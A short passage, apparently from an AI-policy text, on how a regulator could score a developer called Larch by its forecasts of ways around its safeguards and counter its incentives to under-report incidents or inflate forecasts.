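Scoring works only if incidents are found and reported. Larch keeps most of the records and could improve its score by not looking for problems, so the regulator would need mandatory reporting and outside audits. Larch might also predict more ways around its safeguards than it expects, say 50, to avoid a bad score. To discourage this, the regulator can require Larch to use the same forecast in its risk estimate. A forecast of 50 would then raise the estimated risk of an attack, perhaps above the limit, while a forecast that was too low would make a bad score more likely.
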